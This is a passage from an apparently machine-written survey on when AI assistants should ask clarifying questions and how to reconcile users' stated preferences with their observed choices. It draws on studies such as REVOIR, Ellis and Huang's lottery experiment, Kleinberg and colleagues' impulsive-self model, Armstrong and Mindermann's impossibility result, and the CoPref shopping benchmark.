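The preferences in this experiment came from existing rankings, so no one answered any questions. The two-type model also assumes that every user finds questions equally burdensome and that the assistant knows the exact mix of users. Even so, it shows a real problem with tuning an assistant on average satisfaction. A designer could reduce the problem by adding a text box for special requirements, or by allowing an extra question when a wrong guess would be especially bad for a minority, such as travellers who use a wheelchair.

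### Calculating the value with a language model

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant called REVOIR that estimates the value of each question before deciding whether to ask it. When it has to answer an ambiguous question, each turn goes as follows:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It writes five candidate questions and simulates the reply to each under every interpretation.
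3. It drafts the answer it would give after each reply and scores that draft.
4. REVOIR compares the best question, after subtracting its cost, with answering now, and asks only if asking scores higher.

They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user, and another model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. They also ran a version called REIGN that chose questions by information gain instead. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the results included:

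| Method | Average questions | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limits | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, highest word limits | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| REIGN, lowest word limits | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| REIGN, highest word limits | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Asks until its uncertainty is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Model reasons and decides for itself | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Majority vote among 20 such decisions | 5.6 | 0.564 |
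| Model sees the correct answer first | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR asked about two questions and achieved a third of the improvement that seeing the correct answer would allow. REIGN kept asking well after its answers had stopped improving. But the differences between methods are small. The plain reasoning model did about as well as REVOIR with a similar number of questions, and the majority vote did slightly better than REVOIR but used more computation.

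REVOIR had a clearer advantage over plain reasoning with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. When this model decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very little and its answers were less correct. Reasoning for longer did not help, and above the low reasoning setting it hardly asked at all. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it spent the extra effort improving its answer instead of considering whether to ask. Stronger reasoning alone may therefore not teach a model when to ask.

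In the second test, an agent had to cook in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before the food. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of the preferences of users it had not seen. A model trained to ask questions for this task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as the agent that always asked, but with an eleventh of the questions.

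These results support considering how an answer would affect the task, but they come from simulated users. In a check on the factual test, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. But the simulated users don't get bored or leave. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead.

### Acting without asking

Sometimes the assistant can do better by making an attempt and letting the user correct it. Suppose it shows the guest a quiet hotel before booking anything. Four guests in ten accept, and the other six say what they wanted instead. Everyone ends up with the right hotel, after an average of 0.6 corrections. A question with all four priorities as options would also find everyone the right hotel, but every guest would have to answer it. If p is the probability that the first attempt is right, acting first is cheaper when

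(1 − p) × cost of a correction < cost of an answer

In this example, acting first takes less of the user's effort on average as long as a correction takes less than 1.67 times as much effort as an answer. If the assistant were 90% sure of its first choice, a correction could take up to ten times as much. But booking the wrong room without the option of a refund costs the user the price of the room, so the assistant should ask first. It should also ask before deleting files or sending an email.

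REVOIR makes a similar calculation when users can correct its answers. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of its most likely interpretation, which would be 0.6 for the hotel guest. With Llama-3.1-8B, it needed a total of 3.6 questions and corrections to reach a correctness of 0.57. REIGN reached 0.58 with 6.9, and the method that waited for low uncertainty used up to 12 and did worse than REVOIR. REVOIR was the only method tested that reduced the total when corrections became possible.

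This approach works only if the user notices the mistake and mentions it. A user can see that a hotel is too expensive, but may not realise that the assistant ignored every hotel near the theatre. Mistakes are even harder to spot in long pieces of work, such as the research reports in Wen and colleagues' study.

Stating the assumption makes such a mistake easier to notice. The assistant might write, "I've assumed you want somewhere quiet, so I left out the hotels on the main square." This takes a few seconds to read and doesn't stop the work. It works well when the assistant is fairly confident and a wrong assumption would be easy to fix. The assumption should appear near the top and be specific enough for the user to disagree with, unlike "I used my best judgement."

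Showing several drafts is better than asking a question when two or three interpretations are about equally likely and the user can compare the results quickly. Park and colleagues note that people may not respond well to a question about whether an email should be polite. An assistant could instead write a long, polite version and a short, direct one, and the user could choose in seconds. Two 20-page reports would take too long to compare, so a short question or an outline is better. Drafts are also a poor way to settle a missing fact, such as which city the user wants to visit for a weekend.

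An assistant can reduce the delay caused by a question if it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. While it waits for a user to give a hotel budget, it can check which hotels have rooms on the right dates. For a large coding task, it could write the parts that every interpretation of the request needs and ask only before a step that would be hard to undo.

### What developers tell their models

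OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in the February 2025 version. The Spec treats guidelines as weak defaults that a user's apparent wishes can override.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the advice on ambiguous requests. The model should follow the letter and spirit of an instruction, and cover several interpretations in its answer if it can. It should ask for clarification when needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not endorse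 their own request on reflection, such as someone about to send an angry email.

OpenAI's Spec also warns against too much guessing. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" for replacing the user's judgement with its own. The model may predict what a user would decide after more thought, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

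*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a new subsection explains how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a user's preferences. According to Mowshowitz, the model should not generalise too far from this history or let it override the details of a request. A guest who chose a quiet hotel last time is more likely to want one again, so asking about it is less useful, but this weekend the guest may be going to a concert and want something different.

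This guidance is compatible with weighing an answer's value against the burden of asking, but "as needed" leaves most of the decision to the model. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in everyday use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

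According to Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action. Claude Code's question tool likewise lets the model largely decide when to ask.

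## Weighing what users say against what they choose

After a user answers a question, the assistant has to decide how much to trust the answer. A hotel guest may say that quiet matters most and then book a room above a bar. Both the statement and the booking are evidence of what the guest wants, but the assistant would recommend different hotels depending on which it relied on.

### Two ideas from economics

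The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938, when theories of consumer demand relied on utility, which nobody could measure with much certainty. Purchases are easier to observe. A shopper who buys tea when she could have afforded coffee instead probably prefers tea, but if she could only afford tea, her purchase doesn't show how much she likes coffee. The inference also assumes that she chose sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say this assumption is often an acceptable approximation, but add that someone who misses a goal within their reach did not necessarily want to miss it.

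Purchases can't show what people would think of something that doesn't exist yet, such as a new railway line, so researchers ask them. In a stated choice experiment, people choose between descriptions, for example of a slow, cheap train and a fast, expensive one. Choosing this way is closer to a real decision than describing one's tastes in general, but nobody has to buy the ticket. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects definitions of the error that hypothetical choices can cause. Most describe a gap between what people choose when the choice has no consequences and what they choose when they have to pay.

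The line between stating a preference and making a choice is blurry. A guest can say "I like quiet hotels", pick the quieter of two imaginary hotels, or pay for a quiet room. Researchers differ in which of these they count as revealed preference, and this affects what their results mean.

### Why statements and choices differ

People often don't know what drives their own judgements. One participant in the GATE experiments wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk", but later accepted user@domain.edu. Li and colleagues suggest that users may lack a clear and complete understanding of their own preferences, especially on technical subjects. This participant probably listed the endings that came to mind and didn't mean to exclude .edu, so the later judgement is the better guide. But if someone says addresses can't contain plus signs and then accepts an address with one at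 the end of a long list, the rule is probably right and the judgement a mistake.

Statements can also be more flattering than choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) explains that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially acceptable answers, while choices reflect circumstances and trade-offs. A guest may sincerely say they want a place with a low environmental impact, then book a different one because it is £40 cheaper. Mahajan and colleagues found that, in language models, the answer options offered can also affect how well statements and choices agree.

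Choices can also misrepresent what a user wants. Some are habits that people barely notice. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who ask AI models subjective personal questions, notes that people are generally poor at estimating how much they use AI. Participants were surprised when the researchers showed them how their usage had changed over time, and many said they intended to ask fewer such questions. Other choices are temptations that people regret, or the best of a bad set of options. A traveller whose employer books only business hotels by the motorway will have a long record of staying in them, even if they would prefer to stay elsewhere.

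Sometimes users had no preference before the question came up, so neither their statements nor their choices are a correct guide to what they want. An assistant therefore can't always trust the same source when the two conflict. It has to consider what probably caused the disagreement.

### Broad priorities and concrete requests

Part of the gap depends on how researchers measure it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated how important seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, were to them in an AI response. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100.

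Chen and colleagues first measured each quality by a simple feature of the text, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety. People who said they valued a quality gave hardly any more weight to the matching feature than other people did. This is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge, because most of the features were poor measures. For example, participants didn't find answers with more cautious phrases safer. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, they found a link between what people said they valued and how they rated the models. People who ranked creativity highly gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found creative.

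Of all the features, length had the strongest association with ratings, but the survey had not asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. How much people cared about length could be inferred from their requests, but not from their ranking of the seven qualities. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The pattern held even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. Their software caught only about a fifth of such requests, so it may have missed much useful information.

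An assistant would therefore do better to ask "Would you like shorter answers?" than to offer a slider for how much the user values helpfulness. But the benefit in this dataset was very small. A general model with no personal information put two answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding a person's concrete requests raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. Six conversations per person may be too few to learn much, and the result may differ for current models and longer histories.

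*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim against self-reports. Fifty people compared pairs of situations involving work emails and chose which email they would rather have an AI draft. They then ranked four possible reasons for their choices. Urgency came first, but it had no overall association with the choices. The effort of writing the email had the strongest association. Weighting the reasons by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour.

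Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. Effort ranked a close second to urgency, with an average position of 2.18 against 2.06. An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. Participants seemed keener on AI help with urgent emails when these were routine than when they were unusual, although this difference was not statistically significant. The choices were also hypothetical, so the study compares two kinds of stated preference.

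The timing of the question seemed to matter too. Urgency appeared in 66% of the explanations people gave at the end, but in only 20% of those they gave straight after a choice. To learn why a user rejected a hotel, an assistant should probably ask right after the rejection.

### Telling an agent how to take risks

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with real choices when money was at stake. They recruited American adults online and ran the experiment in three sessions between February and April 2026. Each participant did the following:

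1. They chose between the two lotteries in each of 13 pairs.
2. They wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their own choices, and had to spend at least a minute on the task.
3. They decided whether the agent should receive their choices or their instructions.
4. They chose for themselves in 13 new pairs, similar to the first set.

Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's choices in the new pairs, once from the earlier choices and once from the instructions. The match rate is the share of the 13 predictions that agreed with the person's choices. Participants did not know about this comparison during the last step, so they had no reason to imitate their earlier answers.

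Everyone received $5 plus the result of one lottery. A program drew this lottery at random from one of four sets of decisions: those made by the agent with the choices, the agent with the instructions, whichever agent the person had picked, or the person. Every step could affect the payment, which gave people a reason to choose honestly and write clearly. Participants earned $12 on average for 27 minutes. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose instructions contained nothing useful and 23 who had pasted in text, leaving 267.

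Each set of 13 pairs included two easy ones, in which one lottery was clearly better, and five hard ones. The other six tested for well-known departures from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In one case, a person chooses between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, and later between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so according to the theory a person should make the same choice both times, but many people switch.

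| What the agent received | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between 71% and 74% is statistically reliable but small. The instructions added six percentage points over knowing nothing about the person, and the choices added nine. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested the theory. Nearly everyone makes the same choice in an easy pair, so those choices do little to distinguish one person from another.

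Ellis and Huang conclude that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. Their main evidence is that Claude's instructions worked about as well as the participants' choices. However, Claude wrote its instructions from those choices and used about 1,550 characters, compared with 240 for the participants. The result shows that a text can convey the information in the choices, but not that the participants could have written such a text.

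The results also varied widely from person to person. The choices worked better for 46% of people and the instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. People who departed from expected utility theory more often were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. Each extra departure went with a drop of 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. These people may follow rules that are hard to describe.

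Participants could not tell which method suited them. Among those for whom one agent did better, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was inaccurate expectations. Letting users choose how to instruct an agent therefore won't reliably lead them to the better method.

In the experiment, no agent asked participants questions about their instructions. Someone who wrote "go for the highest chance of winning" might have given a much clearer answer to "Would you give up a certain $10 for an 80% chance of $15?" The result is evidence against relying on instructions written without help, but it provides little evidence about how well instructions work when an assistant helps to improve them.

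The measure also favours choices, because agents were scored on how well they predicted more choices of the same kind. If a person wrote that they wanted to take fewer risks than they usually do, an agent that obeyed would score badly. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that they did not study situations where people overvalue immediate rewards or want to look good, and where it may be unclear which preference is the true one. Two choices may also be less informative outside lotteries, which differ only in a few amounts and probabilities. Two past hotel bookings, for example, might reflect the price, the date, the company or whatever was still available.

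### A user with two selves

The problem with inferring preferences from choices is clearest when people are tempted. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who trusts revealed preference will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away.

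Their model applies this to someone using an online platform, such as a video app. The person has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- W is what the person would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more.
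- p is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self, so that the person watches the next one automatically.

A session has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the person would like to leave but can't until a video fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each one wastes time worth W. The expected totals are:

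benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if the expected benefit is not negative. Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.6 and q is 0.8. The company then makes its videos harder to stop watching, which raises p and changes nothing else:

| p | Videos watched | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
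| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Viewing rises by 60% while the benefit falls to nothing. At 0.8, a visit would leave the person worse off, so they stop using the app. A company that looked only at viewing times would see steady success and then suddenly lose its keenest users.

Longer sessions can also mean that the person benefits more. If p stays at 0 and the videos hold the reflective self's interest for longer, so that q rises from 0.8 to 0.83, the person again watches six videos, but the benefit rises to 3.6. The number of videos alone can't distinguish this from the case where p is 0.5 and the benefit is 2. A survey could, because people in the p = 0.5 case would say they had wanted to watch five videos, while people in this case would say they had wanted all six. A few stated preferences can therefore show whether a large amount of behavioural data is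 trustworthy.

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that some moreish things are good. Some videos are both harder to stop watching and more worthwhile, and a host can safely refill a bowl of salad. Their model is deliberately simple, with one fixed set of probabilities for a whole session. But the same problem could affect an assistant. If a student keeps accepting finished answers to homework problems, an assistant that learns from acceptances will offer more finished answers, even if the student wants to learn the subject.

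### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an assistant can never tell a user's preferences from their mistakes by behaviour alone, however much of it the assistant observes. If a guest has always booked the first hotel on the page, and these hotels have all been noisy, the guest may like noisy hotels and choose well, or may prefer quiet but never read past the first result.

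In their notation, a reward function R scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. A planner p, which has nothing to do with the p in the video example, turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any R is compatible with any π, given a suitable planner. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores what the person wants and always produces π. Another case compares a person who pursues R with one who wants the opposite, −R, but is consistently bad at getting it. The two behave identically. More observations don't help, because the result holds even when the observer knows the person's whole policy.

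Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer cannot rule out the second, absurd explanation by preferring simpler explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra instructions, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some useless explanations, such as that people want exactly whatever they do, are among the simplest of all. A realistic account of a human being, with habits, forgetfulness and hundreds of biases, is probably much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with informal arguments and leave it as a conjecture.

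People still judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which people did not get from observation alone. An assistant needs such assumptions too. The formula that OPEN and GUIDE use to interpret choices assumes that people usually pick what they prefer and otherwise slip at random. This works well for careless clicks but fails when someone makes the same mistake every time, like the guest who never reads past the first result.

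Asking the user only partly answers this argument, because a statement is also behaviour, and an agent that believes it must assume that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with trivial things such as the order of the questions. But this assumption is easier to accept than a full theory of human error, and a user can say "I only booked that because it came up first", which an agent could not learn from any number of bookings.

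### Three positions

One position is to follow what the user says. The user has to live with the result, and can check and change an instruction more easily than a profile a system has inferred. Statements can also cover situations that have never come up. For example, a guest who is allergic to feathers can say so, rather than having to reject pillows until the system infers it. OpenAI's Model Spec takes a similar position when it warns models against deciding privately what someone really wants. But instructions are incomplete. In an example from Ellis and Huang, a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover.

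Another approach is to follow the user's choices. This relies less on people's ability to describe what they want, and a real choice shows what they will give up to get it. Lai and colleagues therefore want writing assistants to learn from behaviour instead of surveys. But choices can also reflect habit, temptation or limited options, and a user may not know which choices the system has learned from.

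A third option is to follow what the person would endorse on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues take this view, treating the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose that AI products should serve the long-term aspirations that users state explicitly, which they distinguish from immediate desires that people often regret. In their nationally representative survey of Americans who use generative AI, users mainly valued it for practical purposes such as finishing tasks, finding information and learning. Social or emotional benefits were less common and mattered less to them. Users who felt more able to shape the model's output also reported larger gains in what they could do, though this doesn't show that control caused the gains, since good results may make people feel more in control.

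Nobody can observe what a person would endorse on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which researchers argued for one answer to a puzzle about risk, and some participants changed their minds. What a person endorses on reflection may therefore depend on which arguments they hear, and an assistant could choose those arguments. A person's plan may also be worse than what they end up doing. For example, someone who plans a weekend of museums but spends it in a café may have a better weekend than the one they planned.

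These positions lead to the same answer for most requests, and each is strongest on a different kind of question. Statements are the best source for firm limits and changed circumstances. Choices are better for trade-offs that are hard to put into numbers, such as how far someone will walk for a quieter room. Reflection matters most when a user has mentioned a longer-term goal and keeps acting against it. Iyer and colleagues' emphasis on explicit aspirations is important in that case, because the assistant can hold the user to something they said instead of guessing what a better version of them would want.

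### Treating both as evidence

An assistant can put both sources into the same belief. Take the original prior for the weekend hotel, and suppose the guest says that quiet matters most. People whose priority is quiet might say this 80% of the time, and everyone else 20% of the time, since most people like a good night's sleep. The assistant then shows two hotels at the same price, one quiet and one central, and the guest chooses the central one. Suppose someone who cares most about quiet would do this 10% of the time, someone who cares most about location 90%, and anyone else half the time. Bayes' rule gives:

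| Priority | Prior | After the statement | After the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Central location | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Low price | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Facilities for a child | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The choice makes the assistant less certain of what the guest wants, rather than simply overruling the statement. Entropy rises from 1.24 bits to 1.77, almost as high as before the guest said anything. This conflict is a good reason to ask another question, because one that would settle the matter is now worth 0.53, up from 0.27 after the statement alone.

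The percentages are invented, and a real system would have to estimate them. It should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Three bookings from the top of the page may reflect one habit, so the system should give them much less weight than three careful decisions. The calculation assumes that the guest wants the same thing on every trip.

An agent can update its belief from casual remarks in the same way. *Where and What* (2026) describes a recommender that uses a language model to estimate, for each item, how likely the user's latest remark would be if they liked the item and if they didn't. "Any other options?" is more likely from someone who dislikes the item, but people who quite like it ask this too, so the remark should lower the probability that the user likes the item without ruling it out.

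A language model that receives both a user's instructions and past choices implicitly weighs one against the other. Ellis and Huang gave models both in cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Two users who give the same information to different assistants could therefore get different results without knowing that their instructions and past choices conflicted.

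### Keeping rules that the user can correct

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that uses both what users say and what they choose to write rules about their preferences. CLIPR asks the user some questions and turns the answers into a short numbered list of rules. It then acts on the rules, and the user accepts each decision or names a better one. If accuracy drops unusually far below its past average, CLIPR can ask another question and propose a new rule. It adopts the change only if the new list fits the decisions since the last review at least as well as the old one.

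On three sets of ambiguous requests with simulated feedback, CLIPR picked the preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 64%, 34% and 60% for a version of GATE. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR also did better than the other methods, and participants found it less effort than continually correcting an assistant.

The check against earlier decisions protects good rules from one careless answer. But it treats the user's acceptances as correct, which brings back the problem of the potato chips. Suppose a user has accepted biscuits every afternoon and then says, "I'm on a diet, so offer me fruit from now on." The new rule fits past decisions worse, so the check would reject it. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume preferences stay stable while the system is in use. An assistant for everyday life would need an exception for a user who says something has changed.

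An advantage of written rules is that the user can read them. In an excerpt from the user study, a participant asked to avoid caffeine "after 2 pm", and CLIPR recorded a rule against caffeinated drinks after lunch. Someone who eats lunch at noon might notice this small difference and correct the rule.

### Putting the conflict to the user

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sorts an assistant's evidence about a preference into three states: established, uncertain or revised. The assistant can act on a preference, ask for missing information, confirm what it believes, hedge, or change its behaviour when new evidence contradicts the old. When a user's statement conflicts with their choice, the assistant should usually confirm the preference. If it switches to a different hotel without comment, the user can't tell that it had to decide between the two.

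An agent can often best confirm a preference by asking the user to choose between concrete cases. The options should be close enough that people would disagree about them, since the agent learned little from the easy lotteries. They should also be real hotels at real prices, so that the user is deciding about something they might pay for.

Suppose a user writes, "Find me somewhere quiet for the weekend." The assistant checks the user's past bookings and replies, "Your last three hotels were on busy central streets. Did you want to be in the centre, or was there another reason?" The user answers, "Those were for work. I had to be near the office." The assistant then offers two rooms at the same price. "The Mill House is silent at night but half an hour's walk from the centre. The Crown is five minutes from the theatre, with a bar next door. Which would you book?" The user writes, "The Mill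 House, if there's a late bus back from the theatre."

The first question revealed a constraint on the user's past choices that booking data could not have explained. The second presented "quiet" as a trade-off, and the user's reply added a condition missing from both the assistant's list of priorities and its list of hotels. The assistant also described what the user had done without claiming to know what they really wanted. If it had said "You actually prefer central hotels", the user would have had to argue with it.

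An assistant should ask about preferences before temptation arises. A student who is stuck on a problem at midnight will probably ask for the full solution, even if they would have preferred hints that morning. The assistant can ask at the start of a course whether the student wants hints or finished answers, and say what it will do if the student later asks for the opposite. At midnight, it might write, "You asked me to start with hints. Do you want one, or the whole solution tonight?" The student can still get the solution, but is reminded of the earlier request before choosing.

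## Helping users who do not yet know what they want

Some questions fail because the user has no answer to give. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots can name a size and a budget, but may never have thought about width or tread depth.

### Preferences that form during the question

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed two decades of psychology experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them. The main evidence is the preference reversal, in which people rank the same options in opposite orders when asked in two ways that should give the same result.

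Lichtenstein and Slovic produced one on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, in an experiment they published in 1973. Gamblers considered pairs of bets such as this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 to win 12 chips | 1 in 12 to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 to win 79 chips | 10 in 12 to lose 5 chips |

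People chose between a safer bet and a long shot, each worth 9 chips on average, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

People who stick to both answers can lose money without gambling. Suppose someone values the long shot at 12 chips and the safer bet at 8, but prefers the safer bet. They buy the long shot for 12, swap it for the safer bet, and sell that for 8, which leaves them 4 chips poorer with neither bet. In an earlier study, some participants kept to this pattern.

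Slovic explains that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money in a bet, while choosing draws more attention to the chance of winning. When naming a price, people seem to start from the 79 chips and adjust downwards, but not far enough. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which have no figure to start from, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Two economists set out to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Others eliminated reversals, but only in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

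The effect also appears outside gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make them equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give extra weight to whatever matters most when they choose. An assistant may therefore record a stronger preference for quiet if it asks a guest to pick between two hotels than if it asks how much extra the guest would pay for quiet.

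### When there is nothing to recover

Methods such as BED-LLM and OPEN assume that the user has a profile before the first question and that asking leaves it unchanged. Methods that allow for mistaken answers still assume an existing profile, because an answer can only be wrong if there is a right one. Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate the difference. One calls the pitches as they are, another calls them as he sees them, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Preferences may be like the third umpire's pitches, in that the user forms them only when asked.

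Suppose a hotel guest has never considered whether a silent room matters more than a short walk home from the theatre. The guest might well say "yes" whether an assistant asks about "a good night's sleep" or "being in the middle of things". If the answer is only a passing reaction, the assistant has recorded a preference the guest doesn't have. If the answer lasts, the guest will go on to choose hotels that fit it, and the assistant's predictions will be accurate even if the guest had no such preference before the question.

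To check whether a preference is settled, it is better to ask about it in a different way than to repeat the question, since the same wording tends to produce the same answer. If a guest picks the quiet hotel but would not pay a pound more for it, the assistant should treat the preference as unsettled rather than average the two replies.

Some preferences are less fragile than this. Slovic applies the idea to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. But a guest who is allergic to feathers knows it before anyone asks. So an assistant needs some way to tell which features of a product a user can already judge.

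### CoPref

*Beyond expert users*, from June 2026, proposes a model of users called CoPref. At each turn t, the user has a view on only some of a product's features. This set, written Sₜ, starts small and grows when the agent says something that helps the user form a view on another feature. CoPref borrows three types of feature from the economics of information, and each calls for something different from the agent:

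| Type of feature | Example in clothing | What the user needs | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Price or size | Nothing more | Ask a question |
| Experience | Sequins or a printed slogan | To see real options | Show examples |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Technical knowledge | Explain the difference |

Examples and explanations also work for search features, but a plain question works for nothing else.

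To test this scheme, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Every feature except gender fell into different types for different people, so an agent can't rely on one fixed list of difficult features.

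The study shows that help gets people to answer, but not that their answers are good. Anything a participant wrote in the box counted as a preference. Nobody checked whether these preferences lasted until the next day, or whether other examples would have led to different ones.

The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which agents recommend clothes, films or books to simulated users. Each user has a target item that a real customer bought or rated highly. A user shopping for clothes starts with views on about 4 of the 37 features that apply to the target. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the features they now have views on. The pair succeeds if the user picks the target.

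Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to talk to a CoPref user. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions alone could reveal every preference, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. The best result from any of the five models on any of the three catalogues was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes. In that test, its five recommendations included the target 65% of the time, so some users were shown the right item and didn't recognise it.

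The agents' instructions included a summary of the three types of feature, yet none of the models explained the technical features. They showed examples but often described them using features the user had already mentioned. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly. The smaller and older GPT-4.1 mini did best on average, at 36%, probably because it usually used all five turns and left users with views on more features.

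An assistant that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to explain anything, because an explanation tells it nothing about the user and so has zero expected information gain. The benefit comes when the assistant asks its next question. Suppose a yes-or-no question would divide guests evenly, but only 30% of them understand it well enough to answer, so it yields 0.3 bits instead of 1. If an explanation allowed three quarters of the others to answer, as in the sweater study, the same question would yield about 0.8 bits.

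Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of the examples with complete ones from the catalogue also raised its success rate, from 36% to 46%. But a simulated user can take in dozens of features from one message, while a person would probably stop reading.

CoPref's simulated users are also easier for agents than real users would be, because they need only one suitable message to form a preference and never change their minds. A more basic departure from Slovic's account is that the target item fixes what the user will want on every feature, including those they have never heard of. The agent can help the user notice a preference but can't change it. CoPref is therefore a good model of ignorance, but it omits the possibility that the agent's examples influence what the user ends up wanting.

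### Learning from drafts

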